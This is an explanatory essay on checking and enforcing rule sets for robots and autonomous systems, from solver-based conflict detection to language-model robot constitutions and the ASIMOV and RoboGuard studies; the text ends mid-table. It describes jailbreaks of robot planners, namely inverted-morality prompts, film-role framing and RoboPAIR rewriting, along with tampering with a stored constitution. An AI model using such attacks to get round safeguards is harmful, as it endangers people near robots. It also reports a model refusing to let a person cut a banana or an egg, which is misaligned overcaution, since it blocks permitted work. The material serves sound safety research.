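"When" introduces an event, and "then" introduces the response. "Within" sets the deadline for an action or, if the response is to avoid an action, how long the ban lasts. "Unless" introduces an exception, which can replace the response with a different one. A rule can also have an "otherwise" clause, which gives a fallback if the deadline is missed.

R2 and R3 can conflict, even though both look sensible. Suppose a person falls at minute 0 and refuses help, so R3 forbids a call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, when R3 still forbids one. An alarm at minute 3 causes no conflict because the robot can still call between minutes 4 and 5. The rules therefore conflict only if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall.

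Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This works because R2 always allows two minutes for the call. But the person's refusal then binds the robot for one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. An exception for fires would have removed the conflict and kept the longer ban.

### How a solver searches for trouble

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that finds such conflicts. It translates the rules into logical formulas and passes them to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make every formula true at once. These values describe a history of which events happen, when, and what the machine's readings are at the time.

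R2 becomes "for every alarm at time *a*, there is a call at time *c* with *a* ≤ *c* ≤ *a* + 2". In the example above, *a* is 1, so *c* must be from 1 to 3. The ban rules out any *c* from 0 to 4. No value of *c* satisfies both, so the solver can reject every possible call time in one step.

If the solver finds a history, the tool displays it as an example. If no history can exist, the solver produces a proof, and the tool works back through it to highlight the words in the rules that cause the problem. The tool looks for five faults, each with its own question:

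| Fault | The solver looks for a history that... | The fault is present if... |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that can never apply | triggers the rule and obeys all the rules | none exists |
| Redundancy | breaks this rule but obeys all the others | none exists |
| Situational conflict | is lawful so far, but triggers a rule whose response is now impossible | one exists |
| Over-restriction | includes something the machine must be able to do, and obeys all the rules | none exists |
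| Missing protection | includes a listed harm, and obeys all the rules | one exists |

Feng and colleagues illustrate these faults with a robot that helps people dress. If one rule requires it to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and another forbids opening them for 40 minutes after a request, the robot can never follow the first without breaking the second. Rules can also be over-restrictive. If the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, it has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall and cannot stay for the half-hour that its designers want.

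Redundancy is less obvious. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes checking for it by negating one rule while keeping the rest. If no behavior can satisfy the resulting set, the other rules already imply the original rule. For example, a robot might have to signal as soon as someone asks for the curtains to be opened, and then open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A separate rule to open them within 30 minutes of the request adds nothing, but it would matter if somebody later changed the 20-minute limit to 40.

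Situational conflicts are the hardest to find, because the solver has to show that every possible continuation of a history breaks a rule. Feng and colleagues use a shortcut. Each deadline and each ban covers an unbroken stretch of time, so their tool checks whether bans cover the whole period in which an action is due. This misses some conflicts that arise through a chain of rules. Suppose an alarm requires a call, the call requires the robot to unlock the door, and another rule forbids unlocking it at night. No rule forbids the call itself, so the tool doesn't detect the conflict. Feng and colleagues call conflicts without a blocked response "transitive" and leave them out.

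An older checker, SLEECVAL, compares rules in pairs, so it can miss a conflict that involves three rules. For example, one rule may require a call within four minutes, while a second forbids the call for the first two minutes and a third forbids it for the last two. Either ban alone leaves time for the call, but together they leave none. SLEECVAL also reports conflicts as long sequences of events and clock ticks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to help people without technical training understand these sequences.

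### An admission test for a new rule

These definitions provide most of what engineers need to test a new rule under a constitution. They should load the rule only if it meets four conditions together with the constitution and the ordinary rules already on board:

1. The rule can apply, so at least one lawful history triggers it.
2. Every lawful situation that triggers it has a lawful continuation.
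3. It permits nothing that the constitution forbids.
4. It leaves no deadlock.

The condition on permissions is needed because a rule can allow a forbidden action without requiring it. If a rule requires a forbidden action, the system cannot obey both the rule and its constitution, and a search for conflicts will find the problem. But suppose a new rule says that a probe "may photograph the Sun once a month for calibration", while its constitution forbids pointing the camera at the Sun. The probe can obey both by never taking the picture, so the search finds no conflict, yet software that treats the new rule as authorisation could still destroy the camera. The checker therefore also has to look for situations in which the rule allows something that the constitution forbids.

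Deadlock needs a separate check because a solver can choose events that the machine doesn't control. For the drone that hovers until an operator confirms its route, the solver can find a history that obeys the rules by including the confirmation in it. The check has to require that the machine can proceed by itself, even if nobody answers.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example of a conflict that blocks the controller of a system monitoring patients' vital signs. A patient's new consent settings take effect while the system is tracking the patient outdoors. The settings forbid the tracking, but stopping it would break the requirement to monitor vital signs, so the controller cannot proceed. LEGOS-SLEEC found this conflict in the written rules.

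Engineers have to load new rules one at a time. If two operators each test a new rule against the same existing set, both rules may pass and still conflict with each other. After loading the first rule, engineers have to retest the second.

### A camera that must not face the Sun

Take an invented probe whose camera is fixed parallel to its main antenna, so that both always point the same way. The probe has one constitutional rule, and an operator proposes a new ordinary one:

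```
Constitution  always keep the camera at least 20 degrees from the Sun

New rule      when   72 hours pass without a signal from Earth
              then   point the antenna at Earth within 1 hour
```

The new rule points the antenna at Earth, which also points the camera at Earth, and from far away Earth always appears close to the Sun. The danger is easy to miss because the rule doesn't mention the camera or the Sun.

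The Sun, Earth and the probe form a triangle. Let *d* be the probe's distance from the Sun in astronomical units, so that Earth's distance from the Sun is about 1. If *θ* is the angle between the Sun and Earth as seen from the probe, and *E* is the triangle's angle at Earth, the law of sines gives

sin *θ* = sin *E* / *d*.

Since sin *E* is at most 1, *θ* is at most arcsin(1/*d*) when *d* is above 1. The constitution requires *θ* to be at least 20 degrees, so *d* can be at most 1/sin 20°, or about 2.9.

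| Distance from the Sun | Largest angle between the Sun and Earth | Do the rules conflict? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1.5 units | 41.8° | In some positions |
| 2 units | 30° | In some positions |
| 2.9 units | about 20° | In almost every position |
| 5.2 units (Jupiter) | 11.1° | Always |
| 30 units (Neptune) | 1.9° | Always |

The rules would conflict about 48% of the time on a circular orbit at 2 units, in the same plane as Earth's. They conflict when Earth is roughly in front of the Sun or behind it, so a test with Earth well off to one side would not reveal the conflict.

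The checker classifies the same fault differently depending on which part of the mission the engineers model. It reports a situational conflict if they include the journey out from Earth, but if they model only the years near Jupiter, it reports that the new rule can never apply.

The solver will report neither problem unless somebody has included the geometry. It treats "antenna towards Earth" and "camera 20 degrees from the Sun" as separate facts, so it can construct an impossible history in which both are true at Jupiter. Engineers have to add that the camera and antenna point the same way, and how large *θ* can be at each distance. The solver that Feng and colleagues use handles only whole numbers and simple sums, so it cannot calculate an arcsine, but the engineers could instead add a fact such as "at 2.93 units or more, the angle is less than 20 degrees".

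### An exception, then precedence

One repair is to add an exception. Suppose the probe has a second antenna with a beam wide enough to reach Earth without turning the camera too close to the Sun:

```
when   72 hours pass without a signal from Earth
then   point the main antenna at Earth within 1 hour
unless Earth is less than 20 degrees from the Sun,
then   call on the wide-beam antenna within 1 hour
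```

Without the second "then", the rules would be consistent, but beyond 2.9 units the probe would do nothing about the silence. A check for over-restriction would find this if the engineers had listed "try to regain contact" among the things the probe must always be able to do.

Under the exception, the probe also checks the angle only once, when the 72 hours are up. Suppose another rule keeps the antenna pointed at Earth until contact returns. At 2 astronomical units from the Sun, an angle of 21 degrees can shrink to 20 in about six days, and then the probe cannot obey both that rule and the constitution. The checker will miss this conflict too unless the model allows the angle to change after the turn.

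The other repair is precedence, which means the constitution always outranks the new rule. The probe then doesn't turn when the angle is too small, even if nobody foresaw the problem. But precedence doesn't provide the wide-beam call or any other alternative, and it can hide that a rule has stopped working. An operator might believe for years that the probe will turn to Earth after 72 hours, even though it never will at Jupiter.

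It makes sense to use both. The exception deals with the conflict the engineers know about and gives the probe something useful to do, while precedence protects the camera from conflicts they missed.

### Rulebooks

Some conflicts between rules have no good exception that would resolve them. A self-driving car with an obstacle ahead and no time to stop may have to choose between hitting it and crossing a solid line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company nuTonomy dealt with such choices.

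In a rulebook, each rule gives an outcome a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the energy transferred to human bodies. The rulebook ranks the rules by priority but can leave some pairs unranked.

An outcome *x* is at least as good as an outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y* does, *y* breaks some higher-ranked rule more badly than *x* does. If avoiding collisions outranks staying in lane, crossing the line to avoid an obstacle is better than hitting it, however long the car stays on the wrong side.

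Rulebooks do not absolutely forbid any outcome, so the car always has a least bad option and the rules cannot deadlock it. But if a collision score is very precise, a trivial improvement in it outweighs any improvement on lower-ranked rules, which can give small differences too much weight.

Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change keep every clear preference in the old rulebook:

- ranking two rules that had no order between them
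- merging two rules of equal rank into one score, for instance by adding them together
- adding a new rule below all the others

The probe shows why a new rule has to go at the bottom. At Jupiter, it can either stay as it is, which keeps the camera safe but prolongs the silence, or turn to Earth, which brings the camera at least 9 degrees inside the limit. With only the Sun rule, staying is better. Staying is still better if the operator adds the contact rule below the Sun rule, because the contact rule then decides only between options that are equally safe for the camera. If the operator puts the contact rule on top, turning becomes better.

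A constitution could let operators add rules at the bottom by themselves but require more approval for anything that changes an existing preference. In a fully ranked list, a new rule placed just below the constitution would not affect choices the constitution settles, but it could reverse choices settled by older ordinary rules. The drawback is that a rule added at the bottom has the least weight, even if engineers wrote it to address a serious danger they had just discovered. They would have to go through the slower approval procedure to rank it higher.

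### What the checker found in 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including care robots, a forest-protection drone, a hospital triage system and software that monitors drivers' attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules, between 15 and 39 for each system. They reviewed the rules by hand before the tool checked them.

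| Fault | Genuine cases |
|---|---:|
| Rule that can never apply | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Over-restriction | 2 |
| Missing protection | 38 |

These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. Checking each system took about 20 to 50 seconds on a laptop, which is easily fast enough to do before every upload to a spacecraft.

The manual review had probably removed the obvious contradictions, which would explain why none were found. It had missed the 20 situational conflicts, eight of which were in the driver-monitoring system. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three of the 20 to 33 readings the machine could take. People are unlikely to find such combinations by reading a list of rules.

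Missing protections were more common than contradictions and made up more than half of the faults. The tool could find them only because the teams had listed the harms they were worried about. It also raised six false alarms, all about missing protections, because the teams had described some harms too broadly. When the teams made repairs, 60% of their changes added rules and only 10% deleted them. Each new rule can cause new conflicts, so the teams would need to run the checks again after every repair.

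The study is good evidence that the tool finds faults that careful readers miss, but weaker evidence about how much time it saves or how well outsiders would use it. The people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, though they worked separately from those who built the tool, and there was no control group. The rule writers estimated that using the tool instead of the manual review would have saved them at least ten hours. They also wanted to use it while writing the rules, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an editor in which people can write rules and run all five checks.

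### What a proof takes for granted

A proof of consistency covers only the rules as written and the world as modelled. The model checker used on part of Remote Agent could not find a deadlock in a neighbouring part because nobody had modelled that part.

The proof also assumes that the machine's readings are correct. The home robot's original R3 forbids calling for help without the person's agreement, so the robot could never call for help for somebody unconscious. Calinescu and colleagues show how a check for over-restriction finds this problem, and they fix it by applying the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot then has to determine whether the person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and listening for an answer. If it mistakes a voice on the television for a refusal, the rule forbids the call for a minute and doesn't require one afterwards, so an unconscious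 person could be left on the floor even though the rules are consistent.

A machine can also break consistent rules because of its design. In another example from Calinescu and colleagues, the home robot finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. It is fetching ingredients when the person falls, so it calls for help after five minutes instead of four. Checking the rules alone would not reveal this violation, but a separate tool found it by comparing the rules with a model of the robot's behaviour.

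Even the word "unless" can mean different things. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, give a rehabilitation robot a rule with three exceptions. When a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, unless:

- the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages them
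- it has already encouraged them, in which case it asks what they want to do
- the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse

Suppose a patient completes every repetition and is then in pain. In the version of SLEEC that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the robot appears to follow the last exception that is true, so it alerts the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues follow the logic in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), in which an exception counts only if all the earlier ones are also true, so their robot shows the next exercise. They chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and expect the robot's main program to handle severe physical problems. But a doctor who approved the English sentence might well have assumed the other meaning, and a solver would find no conflict in either.

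A solver also cannot judge whether a rule is wise. It can confirm that the probe will always protect its camera, but if the wide-beam antenna fails, the probe may keep its camera intact and never send another picture. The people in charge of the constitution might prefer to risk the camera after a month of silence, or to lift the limit when the camera's cover is closed. That is a decision about the mission's purpose, and the solver can only work out the consequences.

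### Enforcing the rules on a running robot

Some of these rules now run on real machines. De Sanctis and colleagues built SLEEC@run.time, a program that monitors a robot's readings, determines which response the rules require, and sends it to the software that manages the robot's tasks. That software then puts the required response ahead of the tasks already planned. Operators can load new rules while the system is running, so checking them first is even more important.

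The researchers tested nine rules for the rehabilitation robot with 750 random combinations of readings, and the program chose the expected response every time. Responses took 76 milliseconds on average, and 99% arrived within 93 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took less than two milliseconds, and passing data between programs took most of the rest. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters to a patient or a space probe, but it would take up the whole interval between checks on a rocket that tests its rules ten times a second.

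The time needed to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses made evaluation take about four times as long. With around 300 clauses, this part of the check took up to about 300 milliseconds. The nine rules in the test had far fewer clauses.

The 750 correct responses are good evidence that the researchers translated the rules into software accurately. They don't measure how well a robot recognises pain or tiredness, because the researchers supplied those readings. The rule software ran on a powerful separate computer connected by Wi-Fi, so a robot that lost the link would lose its rules. In a demonstration on a humanoid robot, the software did not yet enforce time limits, so the word "within" in a rule had no effect. The robot's own task software still has to carry out each response, and if that software is faulty, the robot may not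 follow a correct instruction from SLEEC@run.time.

A filter that can refuse commands is closer to an enforcement point. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, built one for ROS 2, a widely used software platform for robots. It uses "always" rules in temporal logic instead of SLEEC. They tested it on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm, whose driving software and arm software don't take account of each other. Three rules connect them:

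- always (if the robot is asked to drive, the arm is in a safe position)
- always (if the arm is asked to move, the robot is not driving)
- always (if the gripper is asked to open, the robot is not driving)

In one test, the robot picked up a box and set off on a five-metre drive. After two metres, the researchers sent a command to open the gripper. The robot dropped the box when it ran without the filter, but in the run with the filter, the filter stopped the command from reaching the gripper and the robot kept carrying the box towards its destination.

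The filter replies to a forbidden command with a refusal, because if it only deleted the command, the program that sent it would wait forever for an answer. If the robot has already accepted a command, the filter has to cancel it, since blocking later messages would not stop the motion.

The filter added about 5 to 8 milliseconds to each action when a single pair of programs exchanged commands. Across all the speed tests, runs typically took 6.5 times as long with the filter as without it, but the test actions were tiny calculations that finished almost at once. The same delay would be negligible in a five-metre drive. The tests used a checker that approved everything, so the results don't include the time needed to evaluate real rules.

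The three rules also seem to leave a gap. Suppose the robot is standing still with its arm folded when it receives a command to unfold the arm. The filter allows the command because the robot is not driving. A moment later, before the arm has started to move, the robot receives a command to drive. The filter allows that too because the arm is still in a safe position. The robot then drives with its arm unfolding, even though no rule has been broken. A check for missing protection would find this sequence if somebody had listed "the arm moves while the robot is driving" as a harm.

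## Robot constitutions written in ordinary language

Google DeepMind writes its robots' rules in plain English rather than in the formulas a solver would need to check them for conflicts. Before the robot acts, a language model checks whether the proposed action would break any of the rules. This lets designers use rules such as "avoid harming living things", even though no sensor can measure harm and few programmers could define it. But how such a rule applies in practice depends on the model.

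### The AutoRT fleet

The idea of a robot constitution came out of a shortage of training data. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) had 53 robots find objects and practise handling them in four buildings over seven months. One person usually supervised three to five robots. A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, described the view from each robot's camera, and a language model proposed tasks.

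The language model's instructions included a "robot constitution". Its foundational rules adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order. Under the safety rules, the robot had to leave people, animals and sharp objects alone. Embodiment rules described the robot's body, which had only one arm. A model then checked the proposals against the same rules.

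The researchers tested the constitution in scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Without it, 18% of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. The share rose to 70% when the constitution was included in the first step, and to 83% when it was included in both steps. In a separate sample of 259 proposals from ordinary scenes, 31 were unsuitable. The second step rejected 17 of these, along with 28 suitable ones. The 14 unsuitable proposals it missed were all meant for people operating the robots by remote control, who refused them.

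Ahn and colleagues concede that a model may not follow its prompt, so they kept people supervising and added conventional safety controls.

### From a photograph to a rule

People wrote AutoRT's constitution, so it covered only the dangers they thought of. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues had models write the rules, starting from everyday scenes.

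The process begins with a harmless picture from a robot's camera. A vision-language model proposes a dangerous addition, in one case a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator adds it to the picture. The vision-language model then generates several situations for the picture, with good and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw to cut off a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table. At the same time, the model writes rules that would prevent the bad instructions.

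The study also used hospital records. About 100 American hospitals report some 500,000 injuries a year to a national database, with a short account of each. A model turns these accounts into scenes with actions that would raise or lower the risk, such as leaving a freshly mopped school corridor with or without a warning sign. Rules can come from these scenes too, but the study's robot constitutions drew only on the pictures. The injury scenes were used as test questions, so they show more fairly whether the rules work on unfamiliar material.

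This produces far too many rules to use directly. One way to shorten the list is to pick rules at random, and another is to have a model summarise them by theme. A third, "auto-merging", goes through the list one rule at a time and adds a rule to the constitution only if the model finds that no earlier rule covers it and that it creates no ethical conflict.

In "auto-amending", a model then invents a case that a rule handles badly, rewrites the rule to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more cases or reaches a set number of rounds. For Asimov's ban on injuring people, the case was life-saving surgery, and the amendment introduced the idea of minimising harm.

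The chainsaw rule below is a real product of the first step. The later steps are invented to show how one rule could pass through the whole process:

```
Generated   I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being.

Merged      Kept. The list already has "I should avoid harming living
            things", but nothing about power tools.

Hard case   A tree is a living being, and the robot's job is to prune one.

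Amended     I shall never point a running chainsaw at a person or animal.
            I may cut plants if that is my task and nobody is within reach.
```

The amended rule is better by itself, but it now allows something that the older rule forbids. The two rules agreed when the merging step compared them, before the amendment. The best-scoring constitutions in the study also went through merging before amendment, so an amendment could introduce the kind of conflict that merging was meant to prevent.

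### How often the rules agree with people

The same paper introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which measures whether a model's judgments match people's. Its evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, with 1,140 human labels for whether an instruction is undesirable. A model has to answer whether an instruction violates its constitution or, if it has no constitution, whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is the share of answers that match the human label.

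Sermanet and colleagues also ran the test with a hostile prompt, which told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution strictly. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's model at the time:

| Constitution | Characters | Normal prompt | Hostile prompt | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
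| 32 rules from pictures, merged | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 after five rounds of amendment | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, merged, two rounds | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, merged, ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average in the last row. Under the normal prompt, the best constitution adds only about four points to the model's score without rules, and part of that gain may come from the wording of the question. Sermanet and colleagues note that "undesirable" is vaguer than "violates the constitution", which puts the model without rules at a disadvantage.

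Most of the gain occurs under the hostile prompt. A specific rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" still works when a model's moral judgment is inverted, because applying the rule requires no moral judgment. This is an advantage of written rules, but the hostile prompt also contained an instruction to respect the constitution, which an attacker would be unlikely to include.

The winning text is about 50,000 words long, so a model needs extra time to process it at every decision. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before a robot uses it, and few reviewers could keep that much text in mind. The science-fiction list scores two points lower but is 24 times shorter, so it looks like the better choice.

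Amendment doesn't always help. Ten rounds reduced the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. The effect of a constitution can also depend on the model. On the injury questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. (That set has only 163 human labels, so a difference of two points is three or four answers and could be chance.)

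### Why this is not a proof of consistency

A solver that finds no conflict has shown that none occurs in any history in its model of the world, while a benchmark tests only a few thousand cases. Each conflict that a solver found in the care-robot study involved two or three rules, and a constitution of 128 rules contains 8,128 pairs and more than 341,000 groups of three. The test questions also cover whether an instruction breaks the constitution, but not whether the robot has any action left that obeys every rule.

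Auto-merging relies on a language model's judgment to find conflicts between rules. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that their constitutions may still contain redundant and conflicting rules. Merging reduced the overlap, but amending brought some of it back because the rules drifted towards similar general ideas. The researchers leave a method for detecting and resolving conflicts, including during amendment, to future work.

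General wording also gives the model more to interpret. "Minimise harm" lets a surgical robot operate, but someone or something has to judge which harm is smaller. In live tests over video, a model with a constitution refused to let a person cut a banana because it classed the banana as a fragile item. It also rejected cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing, though people disagree about that. Another generated rule told the robot to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. A hospital might want such a rule, but it would prevent an unsupervised office robot from opening doors by their handles.

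Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a constitution needs a model with common sense to interpret it. That is reasonable for a household robot, but it means people who approve the text decide only part of what the robot will do. They decide more when they approve a numerical limit, like those in the satellite constitution Glass Box.

The published examples of generated constitutions are mostly unranked lists of rules, although some tell the robot to put human safety above its other goals. When two rules on such a list conflict, the model chooses between them. Asimov ranked his laws in a fixed order, but this didn't prevent every conflict. In the 1942 story that introduced them, a robot runs in circles around a pool of fuel because its orders send it forward and the danger drives it back.

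### A second model and a fingerprint

A constitution in the main model's prompt is advice, in the sense of the Mars rover example. Sermanet and colleagues also propose a filter, a separate "safety brain" that would check each of the main model's commands before it reached the robot's body. They did not build this system, but they tested its central check on seven driving situations, such as steering into a pedestrian or off a bridge, assuming that an attacker had already tricked the main model into giving the dangerous command.

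A second model with no constitution caught five of the seven. It caught all seven when it was also told to reason step by step and to treat the scene as real. It also caught all seven when given one generated constitution without these extra instructions, but missed one when given the instructions and a different constitution of 768 rules. In this small test, checking the command a second time accounted for most of the catches.

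The second model cannot help if somebody has rewritten its rules. Sermanet and colleagues suggest computing a hash of the stored constitution and regularly comparing it with official versions on trusted servers. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Changing a single letter changes the code, and with a good method nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same code. They mention this as one idea and leave the security of the whole system to later work.

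A robot with no link cannot reach the server, so it needs an official hash on board. If the hash is stored next to the constitution in ordinary memory, an intruder can replace both. Storing the hash in permanent memory would prevent that, but would also block legitimate amendments. A digital signature is more flexible. The authority signs each version's hash with a secret key, and the robot keeps only the matching public key in protected memory. The robot can use this key to verify signatures but not to create them. It can then check its constitution for years without contact and still accept a new version when the link returns.

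The robot also needs a version counter that only goes up, or an intruder could reinstall an old constitution whose signature is still valid. Something other than the language model has to make the comparison. The designers have to choose a safe default for when the check fails. On a spacecraft, a failure may mean only that a stray particle flipped one bit of the text, which a spare copy would fix.

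Even a perfect signature check verifies only the constitution's text. If an update changes the model, the same text may lead to different decisions, so the signature should cover the model too.

### Later versions of the benchmark

A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, followed in September 2025. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models at the time on 319 written scenes, 287 short videos and 164 pictures paired with rules about the robot's body.

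GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did best on text, identifying the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenes on average. On video, GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower and Claude's was 27 points lower, while Gemini's fell less. In another test, models had to find the last moment when a robot could still prevent the injury. Gemini's answer was off by 0.75 seconds on average, which could make a robot too late to catch a falling child.

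The third part matters most for a robot constitution. A typical rule in it limits each arm to 10 kilograms, requires two arms for anything from 10 to 20 kilograms, and forbids lifting more. The model is shown a picture and must point to the objects the robot may lift. Models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They could read the rule, but to apply it they had to estimate an object's weight from its appearance. Extra time for reasoning and further training on examples of such reasoning both helped.

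Smaller, faster models generally did worse, which is a problem for any machine that has to work without a connection. The robot models that Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026 are similarly split between online and onboard models. Developers reach Gemini Robotics ER 2, which reasons about space and physical tasks, through Google's online services, as SiliconANGLE reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a model that controls a robot's movements and runs on local hardware. Only selected testers could use it at the time. A robot that lost its connection would have only the movement model.

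Google calls ER 2 its safest robotics model so far on the second version of ASIMOV, according to IT Brief UK. The company also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for "agentic safety orchestration and uncertainty resolution" (Google DeepMind, 2026). The newsletter *gemini robotics er 2 explained* describes it as a test of whether a model refuses unsafe requests to run other software and asks a person when appropriate. Asking a person is a good response to doubt in a warehouse, but it requires a communications link and someone available to answer.

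### RoboGuard: from English to formulas

RoboGuard, presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), lets designers write rules in ordinary language. A language model translates the rules into temporal logic formulas suited to the robot's surroundings, and a conventional program then checks the robot's plan against those formulas.

In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, avoid harming anyone and stay out of hazardous areas. The robot keeps a map of places and objects, and updates it as it moves. If the map shows a person on a stretch of pavement, the rule against harm may become:

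- always (not go to pavement 2)

The model that writes these formulas never receives the user's instructions, so a user cannot prompt it to drop a rule. A separate planning model receives those instructions and proposes a series of actions. The checking program steps through the plan and approves it if it satisfies every formula. Otherwise, the robot may take only actions that satisfy the formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this step always gives a safe result, where "safe" means that it satisfies the formulas.

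They tested RoboGuard with 70 harmful requests in three simulated settings, 210 trials for each kind of attack. The requests included blocking a fire exit and driving into a person. RoboPAIR, the strongest attack, uses a language model to keep rewriting a request until the robot's planner accepts it. The first row gives the share of harmless tasks that the robot completed, and the others give the share of attacks that succeeded:

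| Request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless task | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful request, put directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful request, framed as a film role | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with a full view of RoboGuard's workings | not tested | 5.2% |

The reported fall from 92% to under 2.5% applies to an attacker who prepares the prompt without access to RoboGuard. An attacker who can see its rules and formulas succeeds about twice as often. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. Even if those attempts were independent, 35 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

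Because the checking step is proven, the remaining failures come from the translation. In some trials the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, removing step-by-step reasoning raised the attackers' success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

The formulas can also be too weak. For rules against blocking a place, RoboGuard's instructions to its model suggest a pattern that amounts to "always (if the robot goes to the exit, it eventually leaves)". Like the survey drone's rule about flying home, this sets no deadline, because this form of temporal logic has no clock. A robot could therefore park in a fire exit for an hour without breaking the rule.

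RoboGuard also depends on its map. In the real-world trials, the robot had no rule against approaching a person until its sensors had detected someone. No formula protects a person the sensors miss. Still, it has an advantage over a constitution that stays in English, because engineers can read the formulas and a solver could check whether any plan satisfies them all.

### Watching the robot after it starts

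A filter's approval of a plan may be out of date by the time the robot carries it out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "runtime governance layer" between a robot's planning model and its actuators. The layer checks whether the robot may use a particular skill, compares the action with the current policy, and keeps monitoring while the action runs. If conditions change, it can stop the robot, try to return it to a safe state, or hand control to a person. The rules are separate from the planning model, so engineers can change either without rewriting the other.

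The prototype runs in simulation. Over 1,000 randomised trials, it blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, robots with the layer carried on unsafely 22.2% of the time, compared with 100% for robots without it. Filters modelled on AutoRT and RoboGuard were just as good at blocking bad actions beforehand, but detected nothing once an action had begun. The original RoboGuard monitored plans continuously as the map changed, so the imitation may be weaker. Use on physical robots is still at the design stage. A simulator can supply clean readings of where everything is, but a monitor on a real robot would have to rely on the robot's sensors.

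The same group also deals with updates. A new version of a skill, such as a faster way of grasping, can break a rule that the old version obeyed. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues treat each new version as a candidate that must work with the existing software, stay within the policies, behave acceptably and leave the recovery procedures intact. The candidate runs first in a sandbox and then in "shadow" mode, alongside the active version but without control of the robot.

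This is also a simulated prototype, in which a robot arm goes through six rounds of upgrades. Installing every upgrade immediately gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the checks, the success rate was 67.4% and no activation was unsafe. The shadow runs exposed 40% of the faulty upgrades that the sandbox had missed. When a skill went wrong after activation, the system restored the old version in about 80% of cases. A robot out of contact would have to handle the remaining cases some other way.

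*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in service, addresses what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site, which none of these tests covers. A model can pass ASIMOV-Agentic even if nobody has certified the whole robot or given it permission to enter a certain ward. ARC would add two layers on top of the benchmark to cover these approvals.

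## Glass Box, a proposed constitution for satellites

Barma and colleagues proposed Glass Box in a June 2026 preprint as a constitution for CubeSats, small satellites built from ten-centimetre units. The constitution consists of numbers, so no language model has to interpret it. Glass Box checks each command that an onboard AI program proposes before the command can reach any part of the spacecraft. The preprint is aimed at companies that want to run data centres in orbit, where many AI programs would share a satellite's power for long periods without contact with the ground.

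### Six limits and three outcomes

A digital twin of the satellite supplies most of the readings. Glass Box compares them with six limits. The third column gives the readings from the preprint's main example, and the last gives the outcome that it lists for each broken rule:

| Rule | Requirement | Example | If broken |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Power margin | At least 0.5 W to spare | −0.02 W | Flag |
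| Temperature | −20 to 70 °C | 42.1 °C | Block |
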